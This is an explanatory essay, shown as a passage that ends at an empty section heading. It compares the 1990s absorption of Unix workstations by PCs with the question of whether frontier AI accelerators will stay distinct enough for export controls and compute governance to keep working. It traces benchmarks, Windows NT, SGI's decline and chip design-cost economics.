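# Workstations, PCs and AI chips: does the 1990s merger predict whether frontier AI hardware stays distinct?

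## What does the question mean, and why does it matter for governing AI?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, engineers, scientists and animators did much of their computing on workstations, which were powerful machines for a single user. The classic workstation used its maker's own processor and version of the Unix operating system. Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics were among the best-known makers. High-end models cost $15,000 to $100,000, far more than a personal computer (PC). By the early 2000s, PC vendors such as Dell were selling workstations assembled from PC parts, and the older kind had nearly vanished.

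Developers now train and run the most capable AI models on thousands of linked AI accelerators, which are chips designed or adapted for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China while leaving most ordinary computers alone, and various proposals would have officials register or track the same chips. These policies depend on accelerators being recognisably different from the chips in games PCs. If accelerators merged with ordinary PC hardware, as workstations did, governments could keep such controls only by extending them to hardware that ordinary people own.

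### The machines and how to measure them

A PC is a general-purpose computer built from commodity hardware, meaning standard parts sold in volume to any buyer. A processor can be a commodity in this sense even if one company dominates its supply. In the early 1980s, PCs and workstations were easy to tell apart. Workstation designers aimed for a megabyte of memory, a display of about a million pixels and a million instructions per second. The basic IBM PC of 1981 had 16 kilobytes of memory and a text-only display.

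Both machines relied on a central processing unit (CPU), a chip that can handle tasks of any kind. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012. Consumer GPUs are graphics cards sold for PCs, mainly for games, but they can also run AI software. Larger GPUs made for data centres are the best-known AI accelerators. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which the company has used internally since 2015, is an accelerator that did not develop from graphics chips.

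An accelerator is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Many accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes as stacked memory placed very close to the processor, often several times faster than conventional types. The interconnect links chips so they can exchange data while working on one task, and a cluster is a group of chips or computers linked to work as one system. "Frontier AI hardware" means the whole system of accelerators, memory, links and racks behind the most capable models.

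There is no completely agreed definition of an AI chip, according to Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in remarks that CSET republished. CSET's brief *Why AI Chips Matter* counts GPUs, some reprogrammable chips and some single-purpose chips, even where the AI part is only one core inside a larger chip. On that definition, many phones contain an AI chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end, data-centre-grade chips intended for AI. The choice of definition affects the answer to the main question. AI chips in the broad sense are already in ordinary consumer goods, so only the narrow sense leaves a separate class whose future is in doubt.

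Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, by exposing it to very large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a question. A training run takes far more computing than a single answer, but popular models produce so many answers that inference uses most AI computing overall. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run. Inference can therefore be spread across many places, while frontier training mostly has not been, because it has so far needed big clusters.

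The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Operations per second measure the speed of a chip, and total operations measure the size of a job. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, working at full speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 30 per cent of peak the job would take about 39 days. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator on sale when the order appeared, has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would contain roughly 100,000 of them.

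### Why hardware offers a hold on AI

"Compute" means computing power, and compute governance means influencing who can develop or use AI, and how, through rules on computing hardware and its use. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can easily copy it. A chip is a physical object, and while one user occupies it, others can't use it. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these traits to see who is building powerful AI, steer computing towards useful projects, and enforce rules, for instance by cutting off a developer who breaks them. Their case depends on AI hardware being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and on its supply chain being concentrated. Some of these properties depend more than others on accelerators remaining a distinct class.

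Frontier AI training sites are detectable because they need tens of thousands of chips and the power and cooling to run them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and cooling. An inspector could find a site of that size whatever chips it held. Identifying it as an AI site is harder because most large data centres house general-purpose machines, as the paper acknowledges. At present, the chips inside give a strong clue. If accelerators merged with ordinary server processors, inspectors would lose that clue and have to find out what the machines were computing, which is far more intrusive.

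Excludability depends most heavily on the distinction between AI chips and consumer hardware. In principle a government can withhold any physical good, including gaming cards, but withholding AI chips is tolerable because so few people need them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has presumably grown with the building boom since then, but the logic holds as long as the restricted chips are a small and identifiable group. The paper recommends leaving consumer-scale hardware out of compute governance altogether, and warns that consumer and AI computing may become "less separable over time". Nothing fundamental prevents someone from linking many gaming GPUs to train a model, and the loss in performance might not deter a determined actor.

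A merger would leave AI hardware almost as quantifiable as it is now. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and links in games consoles as well as in data centres, and a developer can add up the operations in a training run on any of these chips. But officials could infer less about AI from the figures if the same hardware also ran payrolls and video games.

Concentration in the chip industry is a separate matter from how specialised AI chips are. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Dutch firm ASML was still their only producer in June 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. These machines also print advanced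 chips that have nothing to do with data centres, so ASML would keep its monopoly even if AI accelerators became ordinary parts. A government could then still restrict who makes advanced chips, but it would find it harder to restrict only the AI ones. Concentration would fall if new manufacturers appeared, which could happen even while accelerators remained as specialised as they are now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ties the leverage of export controls to the concentration of manufacturing, and argues that the period in which that concentration makes hardware governance workable is narrowing.

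### Three meanings of "commoditisation"

People who expect AI hardware to become a commodity may mean any of three changes. These changes often happen together, which is why people use one word for all of them, but each has different consequences for governance.

One is the merging of classes, in which specialised and ordinary machines come to be built from the same parts. Gordon Bell (2008), in *Bell's Law for the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, defines a computer class by its price range, programming environment, network and user interface. Workstations had their own versions of most of these, and lost them when PCs became good enough. Sun, Silicon Graphics, Digital and others had each used their own processor designs, but the machines that replaced theirs nearly all ran on the x86 family, which Intel dominated, so the merger did not bring in more processor makers. Classes can also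 merge in their parts without one ordinary machine matching one specialised machine. Since the mid-1990s, as Bell recounts, builders of supercomputers have combined very large numbers of ordinary microprocessors, so supercomputers and desktops came to share parts even though a complete supercomputer remained far more powerful than any desktop.

Catching up with a fixed level is a different change. Ordinary hardware reaches a performance that once required specialised hardware, even if the best specialised hardware has moved on. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of the process. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training. Hardware prices convert it into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into a model's performance:

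*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. The spending needed for a fixed performance *p* falls, so more people can reach it. In the paper's terms, this is the access effect. The performance effect is the rise in performance for a fixed budget *i*. Large spenders benefit from it too, so they stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling.

Their example is an image classifier that reaches 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and a job that small no longer needs a cluster. The drop did not require many new chipmakers, and accelerators did not become PC parts in those four years. Much of the saving came from better algorithms, which allow modest hardware to match older results even if the hardware itself does not improve. For more recent systems, *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates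 that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ about two years later.

How much this matters to a regulator depends on which models pose the danger. If the worst risks come from whichever models are most capable at the time, rules on the largest clusters still serve their purpose, because the leading developers still need those clusters. But a capability that is dangerous in itself, such as help with designing a pathogen, stays dangerous even when better models exist. Controls on frontier hardware can delay the spread of such a capability but will not prevent it permanently, even if the classes of hardware stay distinct.

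The remaining change is a spread of suppliers, in which more firms and countries become able to make the hardware. By Bell's account, in the early 1980s dozens of companies started to build workstations around the same Motorola processor and Unix, while hundreds started up to copy the IBM PC. Both markets filled with suppliers, but the PCs of the time were still far less capable than workstations. Something similar could happen if China built its own complete supply chain for accelerators. American export controls would become much less effective, although Chinese accelerators would be just as specialised as American ones and just as different from home computers.

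### What a precedent can show

A past case helps predict a new one when the causes of the first outcome are present again. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, as a comparison of AI chips with uranium by Sastry and colleagues in the compute governance literature shows. Both are physical inputs to a powerful technology, both are hard to produce, and both come in measurable grades, so the long record of nuclear safeguards gives some reason to think that tracking chips could work. But those safeguards rely partly on inspectors detecting radioactivity at borders, and chips aren't radioactive. Stolen or published bomb designs have also rarely been enough to make a bomb, because the material is so hard to obtain. With AI, a developer can release an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the hardware that trained it. The nuclear precedent therefore gives little support on these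 points.

Bell presents the workstation's disappearance as an instance of a rule, "Generality always wins", by which a faster-evolving general-purpose computer almost certainly takes over the work of a specialised one. He explains that cheaper machines sell in larger numbers, which lowers the cost of making them, and their performance then improves faster than that of more expensive machines. The rule depends mainly on the general-purpose computer evolving faster. Neural networks moved the other way, from the CPU to the GPU, which was a mass-market product but a less general chip. By 2020, CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* estimated that older AI chips or general-purpose ones could cost tens to thousands of times more for the same application.

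The merger of workstations and PCs is good reason to expect AI accelerators to merge with mass-market hardware only if mass-market hardware again has the larger volume and is improving faster at the work in question. Both conditions can be checked. If volume and investment have gone to specialised hardware instead, the same economic reasoning implies that the two classes will stay separate.

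## How did PCs take over the workstation market?

Workstation makers began the 1990s expecting rapid growth. World sales rose by 40 per cent in 1989, to $6.1 billion, according to figures from the research firm Dataquest reported by Tech Monitor. Sun held 28.7 per cent of the market. Hewlett-Packard (HP), including Apollo, held 26.4 per cent, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC, or simply Digital) 15.9 per cent and Silicon Graphics (SGI) 5.2 per cent. Dataquest forecast growth of 30 per cent a year for another five years. At that rate the market would have reached about $17 billion in 1993, but in September of that year the Los Angeles Times (1993) put it at $10 billion.

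### Five makers and five kinds of machine

Sun's workstations ran its Solaris version of Unix on SPARC processors. HP's ran HP-UX on PA-RISC, and SGI's ran Irix on MIPS. Digital introduced its Alpha processor in late 1992, with a choice between Unix and its older VMS operating system. IBM's RS/6000, introduced in February 1990, ran AIX on a processor called POWER. All five processors were RISC ("reduced instruction set computer") designs, which used simple instructions that a chip could execute quickly. Programs compiled for one maker's processor would not run on another's, so a customer with a lot of engineering software for one system had good reason to stay with it.

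The cheapest complete RS/6000 cost $12,995, according to IBM (1990), and came with 8 megabytes of memory, a 120-megabyte disk and a monochrome screen. Prices were already falling. In the third quarter of 1991, the average workstation sold for just under $18,000, and machines below $15,000 made up more than half the market, according to Dataquest figures in Tech Monitor. In February 1993, BYTE magazine described new models ranging from Sun's SPARCclassic at $4,295 to an HP machine starting at $58,995. The SPARCclassic cost about as much as a good PC and was slightly faster, at 59 million instructions per second against 54 million for a PC with Intel's 66-MHz 486DX2. So workstation makers matched PC prices, though only with their smallest models, before PCs caught up in speed.

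### The race in benchmark scores

Vendors compared their processors using two scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body. SPECint measures work with whole numbers and logic. Its 1995 version timed eight programs, including a C compiler, a file compressor and a program that plays the board game Go. SPECfp measures floating-point arithmetic. Its 1995 version timed ten programs, most of them scientific simulations, such as models of turbulence. For each program, SPEC divides a reference machine's running time by the tested machine's. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A SPECint95 score of 8 means roughly eight times the speed of the reference machine, an older Sun workstation. The 1992 versions used different programs and a much slower reference machine, so their scores can't be compared directly with 1995 scores.

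Office software depends almost entirely on integer speed, but engineering simulation and 3D geometry depend heavily on floating-point speed, where PCs were far behind workstations. A March 1994 editorial in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report put the floating-point performance of a 150-MHz Alpha at about ten times that of a 486DX2. It concluded that the 486 "simply wasn't an option" for most workstation users.

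The same editorial warned that the market might implode, because Intel had given its new Pentium chip a much better floating-point unit. New PCs with a 90-MHz Pentium cost about $4,500, including 16 megabytes of memory, a one-gigabyte disk, accelerated graphics, a colour monitor and Microsoft's Windows NT operating system. The newsletter compared them with popular workstations in fairly similar configurations. The last column below shows each price divided by the floating-point score.

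| Machine, March 1994 | SPECfp92 | SPECint92 | List price | Dollars per SPECfp92 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital 3000/300 | 91 | 66 | $9,995 | 110 |
| HP 712/80i | 79 | 84 | $8,800 | 111 |
| Sun SPARCstation 20/50 | 78 | 69 | $12,195 | 156 |
| PC with 90-MHz Pentium | 72 | 90 | $4,500 | 63 |
| SGI Indy (100 MHz) | 67 | 58 | $10,995 | 164 |

The PC beat all four workstations on integer programs. In floating point it reached about four-fifths of the Digital machine's score for less than half the price. Faster workstations were on sale, and buyers who needed the highest floating-point speed still had to pay for a RISC machine, but a large part of the market did not need that speed.

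Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, took the integer lead outright in November 1995. Slater (1995), in *Intel Boosts Pentium Pro to 200 MHz*, reported 8.09 on SPECint95 for the 200-MHz version, faster than any other processor then shipping. No x86 chip had held that position before. Floating point was another matter: the Pentium Pro scored 5.99 on SPECfp95, and the best chips from Digital, IBM and HP were nearly twice as fast. (A contemporary listing by CPU Shack, *200 MHZ Pentium Pro* (1995), gives 6.75. SPEC publishes a baseline score under strict rules and a higher one that lets vendors tune the compiler for each program.)

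Slater described the Pentium Pro as a chip for workstations and servers that would reach mainstream PCs by 1998. At launch, list prices ran from $974 to $1,989, and even the cheapest version cost almost twice as much as the best Pentium. The chip also performed poorly on the older 16-bit code that many home and office programs still contained. But it ran PC software, and complete systems started at about $4,000.

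Alpha had held the lead in integer performance for three years before the Pentium Pro took it (Gwennap, 1996, *RISC Ambushed by Pentium Pro*). The change affected computer makers' choice of processors. When Data General and Intergraph had to replace discontinued RISC processors in their machines, both chose Intel over the rival RISC designs.

Intel's lead lasted only months. HP passed the Pentium Pro in April 1996 with its PA-8000, and by July Digital was sampling a 500-MHz Alpha with estimated scores of 13 on SPECint95 and 18 on SPECfp95. The Pentium Pro trailed the Alpha by 35 per cent on integer programs and 60 per cent in floating point, according to Gwennap (1996). Most of the Alpha's gain came from Digital's move to the finer manufacturing process that Intel had used since early 1995. Intel released no faster Pentium Pro for the rest of the year, and by January 1997 it led only Sun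 among the main workstation makers in integer performance.

In 1996, the PC maker Compaq entered the workstation market with machines that used only Pentium Pros and Windows NT. They matched low-end and midrange RISC workstations in integer, floating-point and graphics performance at much lower prices. Gwennap (1997) named the 500-MHz Alpha the world's fastest microprocessor but concluded that the low-end and midrange business of Sun and SGI "appears doomed".

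Those judgements are compatible because the fast Alpha was expensive and few engineers had record-holding chips on their desks. Gwennap expected the Alpha chip alone to cost more than $2,000, and it needed 4 megabytes of costly external cache memory to perform at its best. Most buyers of Windows NT machines paid $4,000 or less for a whole system. For most of 1996, Sun built its low-end and midrange workstations around the MicroSPARC-2, which scored 1.4 on SPECint95, less than a fifth of the Pentium Pro's score. PCs had reached the fixed level of performance that most engineers needed, and the makers of workstation chips lost those customers while still winning benchmarks.

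### Windows NT and the count of machines

Engineers could not move to PCs until their software ran on them. Windows NT, which Microsoft launched in 1993, was more robust than the Windows versions for home PCs, and at first it was not limited to Intel chips. Microsoft's programmers had developed it on MIPS machines, and versions for Alpha and PowerPC (a relative of IBM's POWER) followed. Some RISC companies therefore hoped that NT would bring their chips to the mass market. SGI, which controlled MIPS, took no interest, and the other makers of MIPS machines for NT gave up. Microsoft dropped the MIPS version in 1996, and IBM and Motorola ended the PowerPC version the same year. That left Alpha as the only alternative to x86 for running NT. Digital offered FX!32, which translated x86 software for Alpha. The translated software ran at about 70 per cent of the chip's normal speed by some measurements.

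Software companies began to move their engineering programs to NT on Intel chips. At a conference in March 1998, Microsoft and Intel announced a scheme to help more of them do so. Microsoft (1998) listed suppliers of mechanical design, chip design, oil exploration and financial trading software that intended to support the platform. In *PC Workstations Outflank UNIX Counterparts*, published in Enterprise Systems Journal, HP workstation product manager Scott Elder said that small firms with one or two programs switched first, while large firms had to wait until suppliers had converted everything they used. Elder also thought customers wanted one machine for both technical and office work, instead of the separate workstation and PC that an engineer had often needed.

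The research firm IDC counted the machines each year, and journalists have often used its figures to date the moment when PCs overtook.

| Year | PC-type workstations | Traditional workstations |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 831,000 "personal workstations", with Intel processors or Windows NT | 712,000 RISC machines with Unix or VMS |
| 1997 | 1.3 million with Windows NT | about 660,000 with Unix |
| 1999 | about 1.02 million "branded" machines with Windows NT | 609,428 with Unix |

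The figures for 1996 come from the Dutch trade paper Computable, which reported that PC-type machines outsold traditional ones for the first time that year. Microsoft's release dated this to 1997, and *NT overtakes Unix sales*, in Computing, described 1996 sales as about equal. IDC's growth rate for 1997, more than 80 per cent, implies no more than about 720,000 NT machines in 1996, well short of 831,000. The two reports evidently counted different things.

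The break between 1997 and 1999 is larger. NT shipments grew by 23 per cent in 1999, according to Slepner's news report on the IDC figures, so the 1998 total must have been about 830,000. The 1997 figure was 1.3 million, so shipments would have fallen by more than a third in a year for which IDC had forecast 50 per cent growth. It is far more likely that IDC changed what it counted. The word "branded" suggests that the later count included only machines sold under a workstation name, while the earlier one probably included many powerful PCs. Even at the time, Tech Monitor called the comparison with Unix "vague at best", because HP counted as a workstation any machine with a fairly new Intel processor, advanced graphics, 32 megabytes of memory and a 4-gigabyte disk. Once workstations and good PCs used the same parts, the difference between them was partly a matter of marketing.

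Unix machines were easier to identify, and their shipment figures are more consistent. Shipments fell from about 712,000 in 1996 to just under 600,000 in 1998, then grew by 2 per cent in 1999. Sun accounted for the recovery, shipping 285,815 workstations in 1997 and 349,040 in 1999, when its Ultra 5 and Ultra 10 sold especially well. HP's Unix shipments dropped by about a fifth in 1997, to 108,865, while its NT shipments more than doubled to 222,394.

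Revenue shifted later than unit sales. In 1996 traditional workstations still brought in $11.5 billion of the $15 billion spent on both kinds. That works out at about $16,000 for each traditional machine and $4,200 for each PC-type one. Total unit sales rose 18 per cent that year, but revenue fell 1 per cent.

### Graphics cards and SGI's failed move to NT

Workstation makers had also designed their own graphics hardware, and SGI had built its business on it. Most PC companies bought theirs. By 1999 every maker of NT workstations used Intel processors, as Elder explained, so graphics hardware was the main remaining difference between them. HP reserved its Visualize graphics for its own machines, although it built them from standard components. Compaq, IBM and Dell fitted cards that anyone could buy. Jay Moore, an analyst at the Aberdeen Group, said Dell chose the best-performing boards, put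 them together and sold the result cheaply. With this approach, Dell increased its shipments of NT workstations by 80 per cent in 1999, to 249,544, and became the largest supplier.

Early in 1999 SGI tried a compromise, introducing two NT workstations, the 320 and the 540, that combined Intel processors with SGI's own graphics and supporting chips. Glaskowsky (1999) explained the design in *SGI Chip Set Powers NT Workstations*. Ordinary graphics cards had their own small memory, but in SGI's machines the processor and graphics hardware shared one large main memory. The path to that memory was four times as wide as usual and carried 3.2 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Riva TNT, a graphics chip for ordinary PCs, could fill 250 million pixels a second against SGI's 176 million, but only while the surface images it was drawing fitted into its 16 megabytes of memory. SGI's machines could use almost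 all of main memory for these images.

The 320 started at $3,395 and beat competing PC workstations on many design benchmarks. Glaskowsky expected it to outsell SGI's Unix machines. But its proprietary hardware also had drawbacks. Many existing expansion cards would not work because SGI had chosen a different voltage for the slots, and Moore complained that customers had to buy SGI's own type of memory.

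By August 1999 SGI had decided to drop the NT line, which had brought in only $50 million in the latest quarter, according to Fellows. At the entry price, that would have been fewer than 15,000 machines, while Dell was averaging about 62,000 a quarter. SGI also agreed to transfer its team of 3D graphics engineers to Nvidia, which would supply the low end of the market while SGI kept the high end. No one bought the NT business. In October SGI announced a quarterly loss of $213 million, including $86 million related to the NT machines. The Register, in *SGI loss deepens to $213 million* (1999), described the $86 million as money SGI had hoped to get from the sale. Computable described it as a write-off of unsold stock, which is the more natural reading of a charge in the accounts.

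In May 2000 SGI introduced its first workstations made entirely from other companies' parts. They used Intel processors, VIA or Intel chip sets, and Nvidia graphics, and the entry model cost $2,895. The more expensive graphics card had what SGI called a custom version of Nvidia's Quadro chip. Glaskowsky (2000), in *SGI Unveils Generic x86 Workstations*, believed it was just a faster version of the standard Quadro. Rivals already offered faster Intel processors and a newer Nvidia chip.

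SGI could still add software, chiefly its own graphics drivers for Linux. Linux, a free operating system similar to Unix that ran on PCs, let Unix users change hardware while keeping a familiar environment. It still lacked applications in 1999, according to Elder, but many users in the sciences and the oil industry later adopted it. Most other former workstation users switched to Windows.

SGI never recovered. The company history *SGI* gives sales of $3.1 billion for 1998, and Tech Monitor reported sales of $1.9 billion and a loss of $493 million for the company's 2001 financial year. SGI filed for bankruptcy in May 2006.

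### Two ways out

*Exit Strategies for RISC Desktops*, a Microprocessor Report editorial from June 1997, sorted the vendors into two groups before most of this had happened. HP, IBM and Digital had chosen what it called assimilation. All three had large PC businesses and sold Intel workstations alongside their own RISC machines. HP had gone furthest, announcing in 1994 that it would replace PA-RISC with a new architecture developed jointly with Intel, later known as Itanium. Sun and SGI had no PC business and opposed NT, so the editorial predicted that they would retreat into smaller niches and rely on other products. Sun already earned more than half its revenue from servers and other products, and SGI was turning to high-end graphics, servers and supercomputers. According to the editorial, the companies would probably survive, but their RISC products might not.

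It was right about the direction but wrong that Itanium would be the successor. Itanium ran existing x86 programs badly, and few software companies supported it on workstations. In 2003 AMD released the Opteron, an x86 processor with 64-bit extensions. Ordinary 32-bit chips could directly address only 4 gigabytes of memory, a limit RISC workstations had passed years before. The Opteron removed the limit while still running old software, and Intel soon followed with similar extensions. HP discontinued its Itanium workstations in September 2004. Even so, Alex Herrera, an analyst at Jon Peddie Research, argued in Computer Graphics World's *Workstations unplugged* (2008) that Itanium's mere presence in Intel's plans had helped persuade other companies to stop developing the rival MIPS and Alpha processors.

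RISC workstations stayed on sale for years after they had stopped mattering commercially. HP released its last PA-RISC workstation, the c8000, in April 2004, at almost half the price of the previous model (Burt, 2004, *HP Launches RISC-Based Workstation*). HP kept development costs low by using the processor and supporting chips from its servers and graphics from ATI, a maker of PC graphics cards. HP meant the c8000 to keep customers until 64-bit versions of their programs were ready for x86. By the third quarter of 2007 HP was shipping more than 100 x86 workstations for every PA-RISC one, and it discontinued the c8000 that December. PC-derived machines made up 99 per cent of all workstations shipped at the time.

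SGI stopped general production of its last MIPS workstations, the Fuel and the Tezro, on 29 December 2006. It agreed to keep building MIPS systems for two more years for certain customers, such as government agencies, according to eWEEK's *SGI Will Shut Down MIPS Irix Line*. The Fuel cost $11,495 when it launched in 2002. SGI offered no equivalent until 2008, when it introduced a line with x86 processors and Nvidia graphics, according to the IT History Society.

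The end of Digital's line is harder to date. Compaq bought the company in 1998 and announced in 2001 that it would phase out Alpha, and in March 2008 Herrera described Alpha workstations as long gone. Sun released its last SPARC workstation, the Ultra 45, in 2006 and discontinued it in late 2008, according to Hackaday's *The Last Sun Sparc Workstation* (2024). In August 2008, OSnews (2008) noted that Sun was already directing customers on its website to an x86 model as the Ultra 45's successor. IBM's last POWER workstation, the IntelliStation POWER 285, went on sale in October 2005, and the company's sales manual (IBM (2011)) dates its withdrawal to 2 January 2009.

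## Why did workstations lose, and did other specialised machines go the same way?

Workstation makers lost their market while their best processors were still among the fastest on sale. They lost mainly because they sold too few machines to spread the cost of designing those processors. This had been a handicap since the 1980s, but it became decisive in the 1990s, when PCs became fast enough for most engineers, software became easier to move between systems, and much of the industry came to expect Intel to win.

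### Design costs and volume

The cost of a chip has two parts. A company pays a sum *D* once to design the chip, and then an amount *m* to make each copy. If it sells *N* copies, the average cost of a chip is

*c* = *m* + *D*/*N*

Suppose a chip design costs $200 million. A workstation maker that sells 500,000 chips has to recover $400 from each one, while a PC supplier that sells 50 million has to recover only $4. The PC supplier can also use its volume to pay for a better chip. If it spends $2 billion on the design, ten times as much as its rival, it still has to recover only $40 from each chip.

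The gap in real sales could be even wider. Mashey (2006), in *A Historical Look at the VAX*, gives the example of the MicroVAX II, a small Digital computer that sold well for its kind. Digital shipped 65,000 of them between 1985 and 1987, while IBM and its imitators sold about 14 million PCs. If the two processors had cost the same to design, Digital would have had to recover over 200 times as much of that cost from each machine.

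Tredennick (1992), in *Die Like a Man*, estimated that a high-end chip then on sale cost $65 to make, package and test, and that its maker had two years to earn back the design cost before it needed a new design. He put the design cost at $100 million for Intel's 486 and only $30 million for a RISC chip. Four companies made SPARC chips, mainly for Sun, and six made MIPS chips, so they had to divide a small market. He assumed that the MIPS makers split the cost of one design, paying $5 million each.

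| Chip maker | Sales in two years | Design cost per chip | Lowest price that covers costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (486) | over 5 million | $20 | $85 |
| Leading SPARC maker | about 250,000 | $120 | $185 |
| Each other SPARC maker | about 80,000 | $375 | $440 |
| Leading MIPS maker | about 80,000 | $60 | $125 |
| Each other MIPS maker | about 16,000 | $310 | $375 |

These estimates are rough, and Tredennick called his figure for working chips per wafer a wild guess. But the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If the SPARC design had cost half as much, the leading SPARC maker would still have had to recover three times as much per chip as Intel.

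A year later, Gordon Bell reached a similar result with different figures in *New Microprocessor Standards and Markets, Part I*. He estimated that each new processor in a family took at least 300 person-years of work, or about $50 million, including its compilers and operating system. He called a processor that a company designed only for its own computers a "vanity chip". At 50,000 units, the engineering alone cost $1,000 a chip. Digital was also investing $500 million in a factory, which would add another $500 to each chip if it made only a million there.

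High sales volume also paid for more engineering. Intel could afford to run major design teams in Santa Clara and Portland at the same time, so its new processors came out in close succession. According to Mashey, Digital never had more than about 100 people designing such processors in the 1980s, which was enough for one new design and one revision at a time. RISC did have a real technical advantage. When Digital built an Alpha and a processor for its older VAX line in the same manufacturing process, at about the same time and with similar-sized teams, the Alpha was roughly three times as fast on integer programs and five times as fast in floating point. Intel's x86 family also had an awkward, old-fashioned instruction set, but Intel's sales could pay for a second team to rework the circuits of a finished design for higher speed. Mashey argues that enough of this work could overcome a poor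 instruction set.

Still, design costs alone need not have ruined the workstation makers, because they sold whole computers. Even a $1,000 surcharge is bearable on a $16,000 machine. *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* (1998), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, puts the cost of developing a new high-performance processor at over $250 million and the time at four years or more. Spread over four years, $250 million is $62.5 million a year, or about 2 per cent of SGI's 1998 sales. Mashey explains that a computer maker can use the profit on its systems to subsidise its chips for as long as customers find it expensive to leave. This stopped working when a PC costing about $4,500 could do the same work, because the workstation maker then had to cut its price or lose the customer.

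### What engineers needed

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed a well-known theory of such reversals. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, trace it to his research on disk drives. Established companies improve their products faster than most customers' needs grow, so they eventually sell more performance than those customers can use. A newcomer then offers a product that is worse by the usual measures but cheaper, smaller or more convenient. The product sells at the bottom of the market, or to people who previously bought nothing, as the first PCs did. It improves until mainstream customers find it adequate. Established companies respond slowly because the new product earns lower margins and their best customers don't want it.

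PCs followed much of this path. In August 1993, Bell wrote in *Microprocessor Standards and Markets, Part II* that any of the leading processors was "good enough" for most business users. He made an exception for work such as simulation, where time or quality was critical and the fastest machine was still worth its price. He also expected technical users to keep finding uses for more computing power, and paying for it, for another decade.

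So engineers as a group could still use more speed, but PCs became fast enough for one task after another. Someone drawing machine parts could switch years before a colleague who simulated the airflow around them.

The distinction matters because the claim about excess performance is the weakest part of Christensen's theory. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, drew on experts' views of 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had used as examples. In 60 of them, the experts did not think established companies had exceeded their customers' needs or were likely to. The researchers had expected computing to be an exception, but the experts thought excess performance was uncommon there too, because companies kept finding uses for extra power, as Apple did with the Macintosh's graphical interface. Only seven cases showed all four elements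 of the theory that the researchers tested. The study relied on expert judgement, sometimes from only one person per case, but random errors are unlikely to explain so large a shortfall.

A more modest claim is enough to explain why workstations lost. A cheaper product can take over a task once it is good enough, whether or not the expensive product does more than customers need. Customers who always want more speed will then stay with the specialised maker, but if they are too few to pay for its next processor, it will lose them too.

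### Software that could move

Users accumulate programs and data that suit one kind of computer, a collection Bell called a "code and data museum". Processors differed even in whether they stored the most or the least significant part of a number first in memory. Unix made it far easier to adapt software from one machine to another than it had been with the proprietary systems of earlier minicomputers. But every major workstation maker had its own version of Unix, and a software company had to recompile, test and tune its program for each.

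That work costs about the same however many copies the company sells, so volume mattered in software as it did in chips. Bell described a virtuous circle in which a popular machine attracts programs, which attract more buyers, which attract more programs. The process runs in reverse for an unpopular machine. When he scored the six leading processor families, he weighted available applications most heavily. Alpha shared the highest mark for performance but came last overall, with 49 points to 71 for Intel's Pentium. His ranking was an imperfect forecast, since it put PowerPC close behind the Pentium with 67 points, and three years later PowerPC had lost its version of Windows NT.

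NT gave software companies a single system to write for, on machines from many makers. Microsoft offered it on several processors, which in principle also made it easier to leave Intel, but most of the movement was towards Intel. An engineering company that rewrote its Unix program for NT could choose which processor to support first, and x86 had by far the most users. Ordinary Windows programs came compiled for x86, and other processors could run them only through slower translation. NT therefore exposed workstations to competition much more than it exposed PCs.

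Standard connections between parts had a similar effect in hardware. Bell contrasted the older computer companies, which designed every layer of a machine, with the PC industry, in which separate companies competed to supply chips, boards, system software and applications. A company that did everything itself had to be competitive in every layer. Computervision, Daisy and Valid each built special workstations to run their design software, but all three gave up the hardware and became software companies. SGI weakened its position in graphics in 1992, when it turned its private programming interface into an open standard, OpenGL. This attracted more software to SGI's way of drawing 3D images, but it also let PC makers support the same programs with cheaper cards.

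### Commitments to a chip that did not exist

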